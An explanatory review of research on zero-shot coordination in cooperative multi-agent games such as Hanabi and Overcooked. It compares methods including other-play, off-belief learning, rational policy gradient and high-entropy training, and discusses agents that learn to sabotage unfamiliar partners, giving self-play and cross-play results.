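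The researchers' own method, ADVERSITY, hides the partner's identity by changing the story of how the game reached its present position. It builds on off-belief learning, which also reinterprets past moves. At each turn in training, the method keeps everything the new agent has seen but draws the hidden cards afresh, in one of two ways:

- With a set probability, which starts at 25%, it draws cards that would fit if the existing agent had made all the earlier moves. The existing agent then replies, and the reward is negative if the team does well.
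- Otherwise, it draws cards that would fit if a simpler version of the new agent had made those moves. The new agent then replies to itself, and the reward is the normal one.

Both can follow the same history, so no earlier move can tell the agent whether it should help or hinder.

This remedy works only when some information is hidden. In Hanabi, what a player sees is consistent with many possible hands, so the method can choose one that makes the past plausible for either partner. In a kitchen where everything is visible, there is no hidden information to resample. If the agent's own partner always picks up the plate, no alternative history can make an untouched plate consistent with self-play. Mixed-play avoids this problem by creating such positions and continuing from them in self-play.

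When paired with the agents they were trained to differ from, ADVERSITY's agents played at most 0.1 known-unplayable cards per game, close to the 0.057 that off-belief agents play by mistake or as a gamble in self-play. They also caused about half of the three lost lives (1.42). Their failures depended on the partner. The agent trained to differ from a bot that favours rank hints scored 2.2 with that bot but about 20 with one that favours colour hints. The baseline agent trained against the same rank bot scored at most 1.1 with any of the four existing agents.

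### Sabotage without recognition

These remedies don't always work. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) measured sabotage in a task where two agents must meet at one of four points. Leaving the area ends the game, so an agent can spoil it by heading straight for the boundary. They trained eight agents in turn with each method and paired each agent with its predecessors. Agents from LIPO, which has no safeguard against handshakes, left the area in 59% of these games. CoMeDi's agents left in 9%. Only its last two agents did this, and the eighth sabotaged 57% of its games. Perhaps few new conventions were left by then, since the task has only four meeting points.

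Loo and colleagues' alternative uses a simulator to restart self-play from any position that cross-play has reached, whereas CoMeDi switches at only one random moment per game. Their method lowered the rate to 1%.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, identified a problem that better mixing can't solve. In the game below, one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

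| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two sensible conventions are A with C and B with E. Each pair scores 1, and mixed pairs score 0. But training that rewards incompatibility favors A with D over A with C, even though D is worse than C whatever the other player does. The pair gives up 0.1 of its own score, and its column player now makes a stranger who plays B lose 1 point.

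The agents in this game see nothing before choosing, so they can't recognise their partners, and hiding the partner's identity makes no difference. Lauffer and colleagues argue that both CoMeDi and ADVERSITY would choose D. A very low cross-play score can therefore come from sabotage even if the agents have no handshake.

Their answer, rationality-preserving policy optimisation, limits which policies an agent may learn. It pursues whatever goal the researcher sets, such as being different, but only among policies that are a best response to at least one possible partner:

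maximise O(π) subject to π ∈ BR(π′) for some π′

Here O is the researcher's goal and BR(π′) is the set of policies that earn the most reward with partner π′. D is not a best response to any partner, so this rules D out.

Rational policy gradient puts this into practice. It gives each agent a training partner called a manipulator, and the agent mainly learns to score as well as it can with that partner. The manipulator estimates how its own behaviour will change what the agent learns, and steers the agent towards a policy that does well in self-play and badly in cross-play. The manipulators are discarded after training.

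As stated, the constraint doesn't rule out the plate trick. If a cook's usual partner always picks up the plate, the cook never spoils their games, so it can be a best response to that partner no matter how it treats strangers. In practice, the algorithm also gives agents a little ordinary cooperative training with one another, which should discourage such behaviour. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that training ends in rational policies.

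Their results in Overcooked's Cramped Room differ sharply from those of the older methods:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding incompatibility, no safeguard | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Rewarding incompatibility, with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

The agents from the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser when paired with strangers, so that nobody could finish a dish. In a coin-collecting game, the researchers added a square that reduced both players' reward whenever either stood on it. CoMeDi's agents learned to stand on it in cross-play, while agents trained with rational policy gradient avoided it with every partner.

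Researchers would once have seen CoMeDi's near-zero cross-play score as a success, and Loo and colleagues still treat a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores as evidence of diversity. Their Cramped Room agents, trained with a learned simulator, served 10.23 dishes when paired with themselves and 0.43 when paired with one another. Loo and colleagues counted sabotage only in the meeting task, so some of the gap in Cramped Room may also be due to sabotage.

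CoMeDi remains a standard comparison. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) report that their agents do better than CoMeDi's with partners that can follow several conventions. Their agents also test a partner with small actions, but they do so to find out which conventions it can follow.

### Do ordinary agents recognise strangers?

The handshakes prove that agents can identify a partner from a trivial cue when training rewards them for failing with strangers, but not that ordinary self-play agents do so. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) shows that agents need only some information about a partner to coordinate optimally. Drivers, for instance, need to know which side of the road others use, but not exactly how they accelerate. A partner's identity matters only if it changes the best action. In self-play the partner never varies, so an agent gains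 nothing by checking its partner's identity.

Agents can learn to tell partners apart without any reward for sabotage. Mon-Williams and colleagues' cooking agents learned to distinguish fast partners from slow ones, but an agent can judge a partner's speed without knowing whether that partner is familiar.

The closest thing to a spontaneous handshake comes from a competitive game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any one round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) evolved three strategies to take over a population in which a rival strategy initially made up half the members. Two of the three developed handshakes that the researchers had not built in. One of these opens by cooperating twice and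 then defecting, and continues by cooperating if its opponent made the same three moves. The third strategy, which has no handshake, evolved in games where 1% of moves went wrong at random. This noise may have made a fixed opening too unreliable, though the strategy's training also differed in other ways.

Each of these strategies spreads by outscoring its rivals, so it benefits from helping its own kind and withholding help from others, even though failing with strangers was not itself rewarded. Partners who share a reward have no such incentive.

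Ordinary cooperative agents do worse with strangers, and *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) reports the same overall pattern for five standard training algorithms. A lower score shows that the agents' habits don't match, which can happen without either agent detecting that its partner is new. In Cui and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, the four existing agents, none of which had been trained to fail with others, scored between 4.6 and 22.6 when paired with one another. That looks more like partial misunderstanding than losing on purpose. These scores are only indirect evidence, because none of the four agents came from plain self-play.

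An agent's score can collapse with a new partner even if the agent doesn't recognize the partner as a stranger. Lauffer and colleagues (2025) took a self-play agent that scored 240 in Cramped Room and searched for a rational partner that would expose its weaknesses. With the partner they found, it scored 4.6. The agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the room, but the new partner moved counterclockwise, and each waited for the other to get out of the way. This result fits poorly with the researchers' view that Cramped Room has very little genuine diversity, since the two directions are incompatible conventions.

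One could tell such a collision from a handshake by having the stranger copy the usual partner's first few moves and then play its own way. The score should recover if the agent was relying on a handshake at the start, but the two cooks would still get stuck if the problem was the direction of travel.

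## Is misread behaviour the reason agents fail with new partners?

The best-known case of agents failing with new partners comes from the paper that proposed Hanabi as a test for artificial intelligence. Bard and colleagues ran one self-play method 50 times, took the ten best two-player agents and had them play 1,000 games in every pairing. According to *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2019), these agents scored 20 to 22 points with themselves and 0 to 5 with one another.

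The collapse looks worse than it was because Bard and colleagues gave a score of zero to any team that lost all three lives. They note that this rule has little effect on scores in self-play but a considerable effect with unfamiliar teammates.

Newer agents do better with new partners, but still score lower than they do with themselves. In 2026, Chirra and colleagues, who also score a lost game as zero, tested agents trained with a standard self-play method. The agents averaged 24.5 points with themselves and 15.6 with agents from other training runs. They averaged 4.0 with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program written to follow human players' conventions, although the bot scores 21 with a copy of itself.

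### Rival explanations

Many researchers think agents fail with new partners because their conventions clash (e.g. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2022, *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*; Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*). Bard and colleagues found this among their own agents. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner that it could discard its fourth card, while another used different colours to tell its partner which card to play.

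If misreading is the cause, mistakes should come straight after a cue that the two runs use differently, as when a colour hint made a partner play the wrong card in Hu and colleagues' 2020 experiments. They should happen even in ordinary positions that the agent handles well with its usual partner. The agent should also make them promptly, with no sign of confusion.

Another explanation is that a new partner leads the agent into situations it never trained on. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes this as a shift in the distribution of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that make up a game. Gessler and colleagues point out that two cooks can follow nearly the same strategy but take different routes or act at different times. These differences are harmless in themselves, but they can leave the cook's partner in a kitchen state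 it has never seen, where it may fail completely. If this explanation is right, the agent should also do badly in such states with its usual partner, and practice in them should help even if it never meets the new partner.

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, argue that agents need to adapt to each partner, because they doubt that any single strategy can suit every expert Hanabi player. When they let agents continue training with an unfamiliar partner, even those trained with the best zero-shot coordination methods needed millions of interactions to adapt. In most cases, simple self-play agents adapted as quickly as off-belief agents. Chirra and colleagues likewise criticise existing methods for producing fixed strategies that can't form a convention with a new partner during play.

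A failure to adapt would explain why an agent keeps making the same mistakes with the same partner, game after game. Something else must cause the first mistake, because an agent with a completely fixed strategy would do well with any stranger whose habits happened to match that strategy.

Misreading and unfamiliar states are also hard to separate, because one often leads to the other. SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program, works out which cards it holds by assuming that its partner follows the same rules it does. With other partners, it can conclude that one of its cards has no possible identity. When Bard and colleagues paired it with their learned agents, SmartBot crashed in every game because the agents made moves that it assumed nobody would make. Those moves caused SmartBot both to misread its partner and to reach a state it couldn't handle.

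### Training on strangers' kitchens

Gessler and colleagues show with a toy problem, the Button Game, that agents can fail with new partners even when there is no convention to misread. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, and Bob has to name the animal. Button number a lights bulb 2a if the animal is a cat and bulb 2a + 1 if it is a dog. An even-numbered bulb therefore always means "cat", whichever button Alice prefers.

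Agents trained by self-play in ten pairs did well with their own partners and badly with the others. Each Bob had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner. The bulb is a grounded cue, but an agent may still learn how to respond to it in only a few cases if its partner always does the same thing.

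The researchers then tried a similar remedy in the original Overcooked. They trained ten agents as follows, repeating the cycle ten times:

1. All the agents play some games in every pairing, and the program saves every tenth state.
2. Each agent then trains with a copy of itself, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state.

Agents from different runs never trained together, so they had no chance to agree on conventions directly. Ten ordinary self-play agents, with the same total amount of training, served as a comparison. The last column below gives the rise in cross-play as a share of the ordinary agents' gap:

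share = (augmented cross-play − ordinary cross-play) / (ordinary self-play − ordinary cross-play)

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Augmented self-play | Augmented cross-play | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 | no real gap |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 | no gap |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 | 86% |
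| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 | 90% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 | 78% |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents fail with strangers in the original Overcooked mostly because they have seen too few states, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. An agent that starts training in a kitchen as strangers left it still learns what its own copy would do next. If strangers' positions and carried objects had meant something quite different, this training would have taught the agent to misread them. Cross-play scores rose steeply, so most cues in these kitchens probably mean much the same whichever agent is cooking.

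The claim that the new training "nearly" closes the gap in every layout is too strong. In Coordination Ring, the augmented agents still score 71 points less with strangers than with themselves, while the gap for ordinary agents is 118 points. The augmented agents' self-play scores also rose by 55 points because some of them found more efficient ways to cook, and better cooks usually do better with any partner.

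Another problem is that the saved states came from the same ten agents that later played one another, so each agent had practised in kitchens that its future partners had helped to create. Sharing those states may have drawn the agents towards the same habits. For example, a cook that often starts in the middle of someone else's clockwise circuit has a reason to learn to go clockwise. A stricter test would use partners that had not contributed to the saved states.

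A small gap doesn't prove that agents can handle new partners, either. Cramped Room has almost no gap, yet the self-play agent that Lauffer and colleagues studied in that layout scored 4.6 with a partner that went round the room the other way. Gessler and colleagues also played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. When a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down again.

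### Kitchens where the recipe is hidden

OvercookedV2 was partly a response to this finding. Its new layouts show the recipe to only one cook. Besides the Demo Cook layouts, it has Grounded Coordination layouts, where a cook can press a button to display the recipe for a while, but the team loses points when the button is pressed. The Test-Time layouts have no such button, and the cooks find out whether they had the right recipe only after a delivery.

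| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Augmented self-play | Augmented cross-play | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 | 56% |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 192 | 60 | 13% |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 | 18% |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 | −2% |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 | 12% |
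| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | 137 | −12 | 8% |

Practice in unfamiliar states helped much less here than in Demo Cook Simple, where it closed over half of the gap. In that layout, the pot's contents are a grounded cue, so a cook that has started from many different kitchens can learn to recognise it in more of them. In Test-Time Simple, a stranger's signal could mean either recipe, and training with a copy of itself gives a cook practice only with its own code. The Grounded Coordination layouts offer a reliable cue, but self-play pairs can avoid the button's penalty by inventing a signal that has none, and starting from different states doesn't remove that incentive.

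Demo Cook Wide doesn't fit this explanation, because the pot reveals the recipe there too but the share is only 13%. Gessler and colleagues don't say why. The larger kitchen may have more states to cover, or it may give the cooks more chances to invent private signals.

The shares are also rough for other reasons. Cross-play scores vary widely between pairings, with standard deviations of 50 to 124 points, so most of the smaller improvements could be chance. Wrong deliveries lose points, so several scores are below zero, which is what a pair would get by doing nothing. In Grounded Coordination Simple, the rise from −55 to −17 may mean only that the cooks delivered fewer wrong soups.

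Self-play is also too high a target in some layouts, because strangers lose reward when they use the button, and in the Test-Time layouts they have to waste some deliveries learning what a signal means. They could still do far better than these agents, as the programs written by coding agents do on all six layouts.

Misreading does not necessarily explain whatever gap remains, either. The agents in the new layouts have a memory, but the procedure saves only states of the kitchen, not what a cook would remember on reaching them. An agent therefore apparently starts in the middle of a stranger's game with an empty memory, whereas in a real game it would remember everything the stranger had done. The training covers unfamiliar states but not unfamiliar histories, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

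Recorded games offer a little evidence. Gessler and colleagues saw self-play agents signal the recipe by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With new partners, some agents stopped working and others kept delivering the wrong dish. Stopping looks more like confusion in an unfamiliar state, while delivering the wrong dish looks more like misreading a signal. The researchers didn't report how often each failure occurred.

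### When everything is visible

Misreading may matter even when nobody has hidden information, although the original Overcooked might suggest otherwise. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which four agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid, in full view of one another, and each has to reach a different one of four goals. Self-play agents averaged 990 points with their training partners and 77 with strangers. Kang and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of equally good arrangements, since there are 24 ways to assign four agents to four goals.

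Conflicting assignments alone probably can't account for such a low score. According to the paper, the reward is proportional to the number of agents that reach different goals. If four agents each walked to a random goal and stayed there, they would cover 2.7 goals on average, and 1.7 of the agents would have a goal to themselves. That should earn between 42% and 68% of the full reward, depending on how the rule treats two agents at one goal. The strangers earned 8%, so unless the rule is stricter than it sounds, many of them must have failed to settle on a goal. That would make sense if a clash over goals put them in states they had never trained on.

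### Evidence from Hanabi

The case for misreading is stronger in Hanabi, where Fukushima and Puphal's level-5 agents failed far more often when acting on a level-1 partner's colour hint than when acting on one in self-play. Agents that rely less on conventions also tend to see their scores drop less with new partners. In three-player games, Hu and colleagues found that other-play agents averaged 24.0 in self-play and 17.4 in cross-play, while off-belief agents had a much smaller gap between the two.

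Jeon and Kim (2023), in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games*, compared the moves that different Hanabi agents would choose in the same positions. The more two agents differed, the worse they scored together, with a correlation of −0.978. Misread moves could explain this, but so could unfamiliar positions, since partners who act differently also lead each other into those. One of the 11 learned agents differed from all the others and failed with all of them, and this agent alone could account for much of the correlation.

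Entropy regularisation, which rewards agents for keeping their choices somewhat random while they learn, provides better evidence. In Chirra and colleagues' tests, agents trained with a lot of it averaged 24.4 points with agents from other runs, almost the same as in self-play. Random moves take agents into more states, so they might mainly have become better at coping with unfamiliar ones. But then they should have improved with the Will-Hanabi bot too, and their average with it barely changed, from 4.0 to 4.4. More likely, the separate runs had come to use hints in the same way. This agrees with a theorem in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) that, with enough entropy regularisation, a simplified kind of learner always reaches the same joint policy, wherever training starts.

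The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how researchers train their agents, though not every detail matters. Wolski and colleagues trained other-play agents for Yōkai with 22 versions of the same algorithm, varying the network, the learning-rate schedule and other settings, and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with unfamiliar partners trained with the same version and 4.85 with those trained with another.

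### An experiment to isolate misreading

To isolate misreading, a researcher would have to change what a cue means without changing how familiar the game is. One way is to let an agent play with its usual partner and bring in a stranger for a single move:

1. Stop the game when the usual partner is about to give a hint.
2. Let an agent from another run choose the hint, and keep only the cases where the usual partner often gives that hint in similar positions.
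3. Give the seat back to the usual partner, and record the agent's next move and the final score.

The agent would see nothing unusual, so if it wasted a card, it would have misread the stranger's reason for the hint. Having the usual partner choose at random from the same familiar hints would show how much harm any badly chosen hint does.

The opposite test would put the agent and its usual partner into a position reached by agents that had not trained together. If the pair did badly there, unfamiliar states would be enough to explain the failure. This test would be easy in the original Overcooked, where Gessler and colleagues' agents had no memory to reconstruct. Gessler and colleagues trained agents from such positions but don't report how well ordinary self-play agents perform from them with their usual partners.

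Nobody appears to have published this pair of tests. Muglich and colleagues came closest, by improving an agent's ability to read hints without giving it more partners. They took 13 self-play agents that averaged 24.0 points with themselves and 6.3 with one another. They trained a new agent with six of these and then had it play with the other seven. In one version, the new agent also received the internal state of a belief model, a network trained on the six agents' games to predict a player's hidden cards from the history of play.

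With the seven unfamiliar partners, the new agent averaged 10.3 points without the belief model and 12.4 with it. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it closes about 15% of the gap to the partners' self-play average. In a similar test with other-play agents, whose conventions differ less, the average rose only from 17.5 to 18.3. The belief model may also have helped the agent count cards or remember the game, so better reading of conventions may not explain all of the gain.

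The gain was small even though belief models trained on several agents predicted cards in an unfamiliar agent's games almost as accurately as a model trained on that agent did. The unfamiliar partners had no belief model, and they still interpreted the new agent's hints by the conventions of their own training run.

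## Does it help to stop agents forming arbitrary conventions?

Learning to read a stranger's hints better does little for an agent if the stranger still interprets the agent's hints by a private code. A designer who can choose how both agents train may do better to prevent such codes from forming. This has worked almost perfectly in two-player Hanabi. Agents from separate runs of an ordinary self-play method average under 16 points together, but agents trained separately with the best methods for avoiding arbitrary conventions score above 24 together, matching their self-play scores. Results in other games are much weaker.

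### Other-play

The lever game described earlier shows the idea behind other-play, the earliest of these methods. If all ten levers were worth 1 point, two strangers would have no basis for picking the same one and would average only 0.1 points. Cutting one lever to 0.9 makes it stand out, and strangers who both pull it get 0.9 every time. Hu and colleagues (2020) point out that self-play would never choose this lever, because two agents that train together can always settle on one worth 1 point.

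Other-play finds it by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry, written φ, relabels states, actions and observations without changing the rules or the rewards. Any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but none of them moves the 0.9 lever. Applying φ to a policy π gives φ(π), which behaves as π did but under the new labels. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), whereas other-play maximises

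average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

The other-play score is the expected score when the partner follows its usual policy under a random relabelling. A pair that always pulls lever 3 scores 1 in self-play. If the partner's levers are relabelled at random, it pulls lever 3 one time in nine, so the pair's other-play score is 0.11. A pair that always pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0.9 on both measures.

Designers can stop agents forming arbitrary conventions without changing the learning algorithm. At the start of each training game, the program picks a separate relabelling for each agent and applies it to everything that agent sees and does. In Hanabi, the possible relabellings are the 120 ways of reordering the five colours. When one player says "red", its partner may hear "blue" in one game and "green" in the next, so the agents can't establish a rule like "red means discard". The hint keeps its literal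 content, because the partner still learns which of its cards share a colour and how far that colour's stack has got.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on top of the Simplified Action Decoder. For each version they trained 12 agents, using four network designs and three random seeds.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
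| With an auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered self-play scores and raised cross-play scores about sixfold. The auxiliary task, in which the network also learns to predict whether each card is playable, discardable or unknown, raised cross-play scores slightly more by itself, although it doesn't involve relabelling colours. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on grounded information. Newer methods have beaten all of these scores.

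Other-play agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly in cross-play, but as the networks grew, different runs found different strategies. One was the rule described earlier, that any colour hint means "play the fifth card", which stays the same when the colours are reordered. Other agents used colour hints in ways a person could follow more easily, either to make a partner keep a card or to prepare for a rank hint that would identify it.

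Network design may matter less in other settings. Wolski and colleagues paired Yōkai agents from different versions of other-play. The agents used two types of recurrent network, and the mixed pairs coordinated as well as pairs from the same version.

### What relabelling leaves open

The surviving colour rule is an example of a general weakness of other-play. Treutlein and colleagues showed that a game can have several policies that are equally good under other-play but don't work together. In their example, two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They gain a point when their choices match and lose one when they don't, and after the first round each sees which lever the other pulled.

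Without labels, the players can only guess in the first round. If they happen to match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they guess again. If both players follow the same rule, they average 0.5 points over the two rounds. But if one repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a miss in the second, and the average falls to −0.5. Across independent runs, other-play learned both rules.

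Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this kind of tie, rather than poor training, may explain why the basic other-play agents in Hanabi scored more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play. The different strategies that appeared with larger networks fit that explanation, though nobody has shown that they were equally good.

Treutlein and colleagues also tried a remedy in which each designer trains several policies with other-play and keeps the one that a shared scoring function ranks highest. The function was a neural network with random weights that turned the record of a game into a number. When all designers used the same weights, policies from different designers came close to the best possible score when paired. They still reject this as a solution, because zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without agreeing on an arbitrary function beforehand. A preference for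 repeating what worked would be easier to defend, but it wouldn't settle every game. In another of their examples, the best policies under other-play have one particular player change levers after a mismatch, and there is no sensible way to decide which player that should be.

Other-play can't help the players agree if the options stay equal throughout the game. Benintendi and colleagues note that it stops each run from settling on its own arbitrary choice among five equal cards, but leaves the players with no basis for choosing one.

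Designers also have to know the symmetries in advance. That is easy in Hanabi, where only the colours are interchangeable. In OvercookedV2, the symmetries depend on the layout. For Yōkai, Ruhdorfer and colleagues used colour permutations and board rotations, because they consider listing every symmetry of a complex game generally intractable.

Some later work loosens this requirement. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns a broader set of transformations, including equivalences that go beyond relabelling. Hanabi agents trained with 11 of these transformations averaged 23.59 points on the matching other-play objective. That score comes from play with transformed copies, so it doesn't show how well agents from separate runs would coordinate. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) builds symmetries into the network and reports that this works well in Hanabi even without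 the full set of symmetries.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning removes the circular reasoning that sustains a private convention, and it doesn't need a list of symmetries to do so. In such a convention, Alice gives a hint to mean "play" because Bob takes it that way, and Bob takes it that way because Alice gives it for that reason.

The method, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, fixes how Bob interprets what Alice has already done. It starts from a reference policy π₀, usually one that picks moves at random. The agent interprets all past moves as if π₀ had made them, but expects everyone to follow π₁, the policy it is now learning, from this point on. It values an action a as follows:

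Q(a | τⁱ) = average over τ of [reward for a now + later reward under π₁]

Here τⁱ is everything agent i has seen and done, and τ is a full history, including the hidden cards. The average weights each τ by how probable it would be, given τⁱ, if π₀ had made every earlier move.

In Hanabi, each turn of training goes like this:

1. The agent chooses a move based on what it has seen in the real game.
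2. A belief model, trained beforehand on games played by π₀, draws a new hand for the agent that fits those observations.
3. The program makes the same move in this invented version of the game, and the partner replies using the current π₁.
4. The agent updates its estimate of the move's value from the rewards in the invented game and the estimated value of its next position there.
5. The real game continues with the agent's move and its real cards.

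For example, suppose the partner says "green" and points at the player's newest card. The green stack has reached 2, and the player can see no other green cards. The card could be any of the eight unseen green cards: two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and a 5. Only a 3 can be played next.

An agent trained with a random π₀, known as level 1, can infer that this card is green and its other four aren't, and by counting, that the card has a 2/8 (25%) chance of being playable. It can't infer that the card is more likely to be a 3 because the partner spent a token on it, or that the other cards are less useful because the partner passed over them. A random player would have been just as likely to say "green" whatever the card's rank.

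A level 1 agent can still plan around how its partner will act. It gives informative hints because it expects the partner to make good use of the facts they reveal, even though it infers nothing from the choice of hint when it receives one.

Training then starts again with level 1 as the reference policy. A level-2 agent interprets the green hint as if a level-1 agent had given it, and level-1 agents tend to share useful facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a level-1 agent would give this hint 30% of the time if the card were playable and 10% of the time if it weren't. The level-2 agent's belief that the card is playable then rises from 25% to 50%, since (0.25 × 0.3) / (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.5. A level-3 agent interprets the hint as if a level-2 agent had given it, and so on.

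The game with the cat and the dog shows why the agent treats past and future moves differently. In the 2021 version, removing the wall loses 5 points, and Alice can quit for 1 point or Bob for 0.5. Self-play pairs use the light as a code and score 10, but with strangers they score 10 or −10, depending on whether the two codes agree. An off-belief Bob treats the light as a random choice, so he still thinks a cat and a dog equally likely. Guessing would score 0 on average, so he would quit instead. Alice can work out that the light won't help him, so she removes the wall, which earns 5 points with any partner trained with the same method.

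Hu and colleagues compared this with a simpler approach, in which the agent learns the best response to a random partner. When this agent plays Alice, it quits immediately. In its training, Bob acts at random even after he has seen the animal, so removing the wall would bring a penalty and no benefit.

In a turn-based game of limited length, off-belief learning in theory always gives the same policy for a given reference policy, π₀. The reference policy fixes what each player believes, so the last player's best move doesn't depend on anybody's habits. That settles the best move for the player before, and so on back to the start of the game. The guarantee fails if players act at the same time. If two players must press the same one of two buttons in a single round, there are no past moves to reinterpret, so the method is no different from self-play. A designer can treat simultaneous moves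 as sequential, but the resulting policy may depend on the order chosen. This matters for kitchen games, where both cooks move at once.

| Off-belief level (2021) | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 0.34 |

At level 1, a Hanabi team relies almost entirely on the literal content of hints, and it knows both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays. Higher levels form conventions. They play fewer cards that they have fully identified and infer more from their partner's behaviour, so their plays succeed far more often than you would expect from the literal content alone. But separate runs form nearly the same conventions, because each level builds on what the level below already does.

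The gap between self-play and cross-play widens slightly, probably because of errors in training, since the theory predicts no gap. In the cat and dog game, higher levels began to differ between runs. Hu and colleagues explain that some positions come up too rarely for the agents to learn them well, and that each new level amplifies the errors of the last.

### High-entropy training

The simplest of the methods changes one number in ordinary self-play. Learning algorithms often include a small bonus for entropy, the randomness of an agent's choices. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* gives this bonus a much larger weight, α, than usual. Its first example is a one-round game in which both players receive the number in the cell they choose together:

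| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play pairs settle on A or B, and either earns them 2 points. When agents from different runs are paired, they average zero, because half the time one picks A and the other picks B. Action C earns 1 point with any partner.

With the bonus, training can come to rest only at a policy of the form

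π(a | τ) ∝ exp(Q(a | τ) / α)

so a large α makes an agent respond only weakly to differences in value. Suppose that early in training the partner happens to pick A with probability 0.32, B with 0.28 and C with 0.40. These numbers are invented, but the rest follows from the game. A is now worth 0.48 on average, B 0.32 and C 1. If α is 2, the formula gives a reply that picks A with probability 0.31 and B with 0.29. The partner's lean of four percentage points towards A has shrunk to about two, and as the players go on adjusting to each other, it dies out. If α is 0.5, the reply leans six points towards A. The lean then grows until both players mostly choose A, and a run that started with a slight lean the other way would end up at B.

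In the paper's experiments with this game, agents stopped favouring A or B between α = 1.0 and α = 1.2. They still play A and B some of the time, so after training the researchers have each agent always take its most probable action. In this game that action is C, so every pair of strangers scores 1.

The theorem mentioned earlier, that enough entropy always leads an idealised learner to the same policy, holds in every Dec-POMDP once α exceeds some finite value. That policy must respect the game's symmetries, because otherwise relabelling it would give a second end point. The idealised learner stores separate values for every possible history, computes its updates exactly and makes them in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the theorem also covered learning in noisy steps, which is closer to practice, but the researchers found a mistake in that part of the proof and now present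 that result as a conjecture.

In Hanabi, the effect is very large. The table compares agents trained with α = 0.01 to agents trained with α = 0.05 (0.08 for five players).

| Players | Self-play, low α | Cross-play, low α | Self-play, high α | Cross-play, high α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
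| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With four or five players, agents trained in the usual way score very well with their own partners but almost nothing with partners they didn't train with (cross-play). Raising α removes nearly all of the gap between the two scores. The five-player result also depends on the network design, and a different design raised the cross-play score to 23.59.

Agents without memory needed a much larger α before separate runs became compatible. The researchers suggest that an agent that remembers only its latest observation struggles to work out what its partner meant and has to convey information through very specialised conventions.

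Chirra and colleagues tested saved agents from these methods again in November 2026, in two-player games:

| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 |
| High entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 |
| Off-belief, level 4 (2021 agents) | 24.12 | 23.76 |
| Off-belief, level 6 (newer implementation) | 24.35 | 24.32 |

Agents from separate high-entropy training runs score only 0.05 points less with each other than with copies of themselves, and for level-6 off-belief agents the difference is 0.03. Both agents in each pair were trained with the same method, so the scores don't show how the agents would do with people or with bots that follow human conventions.

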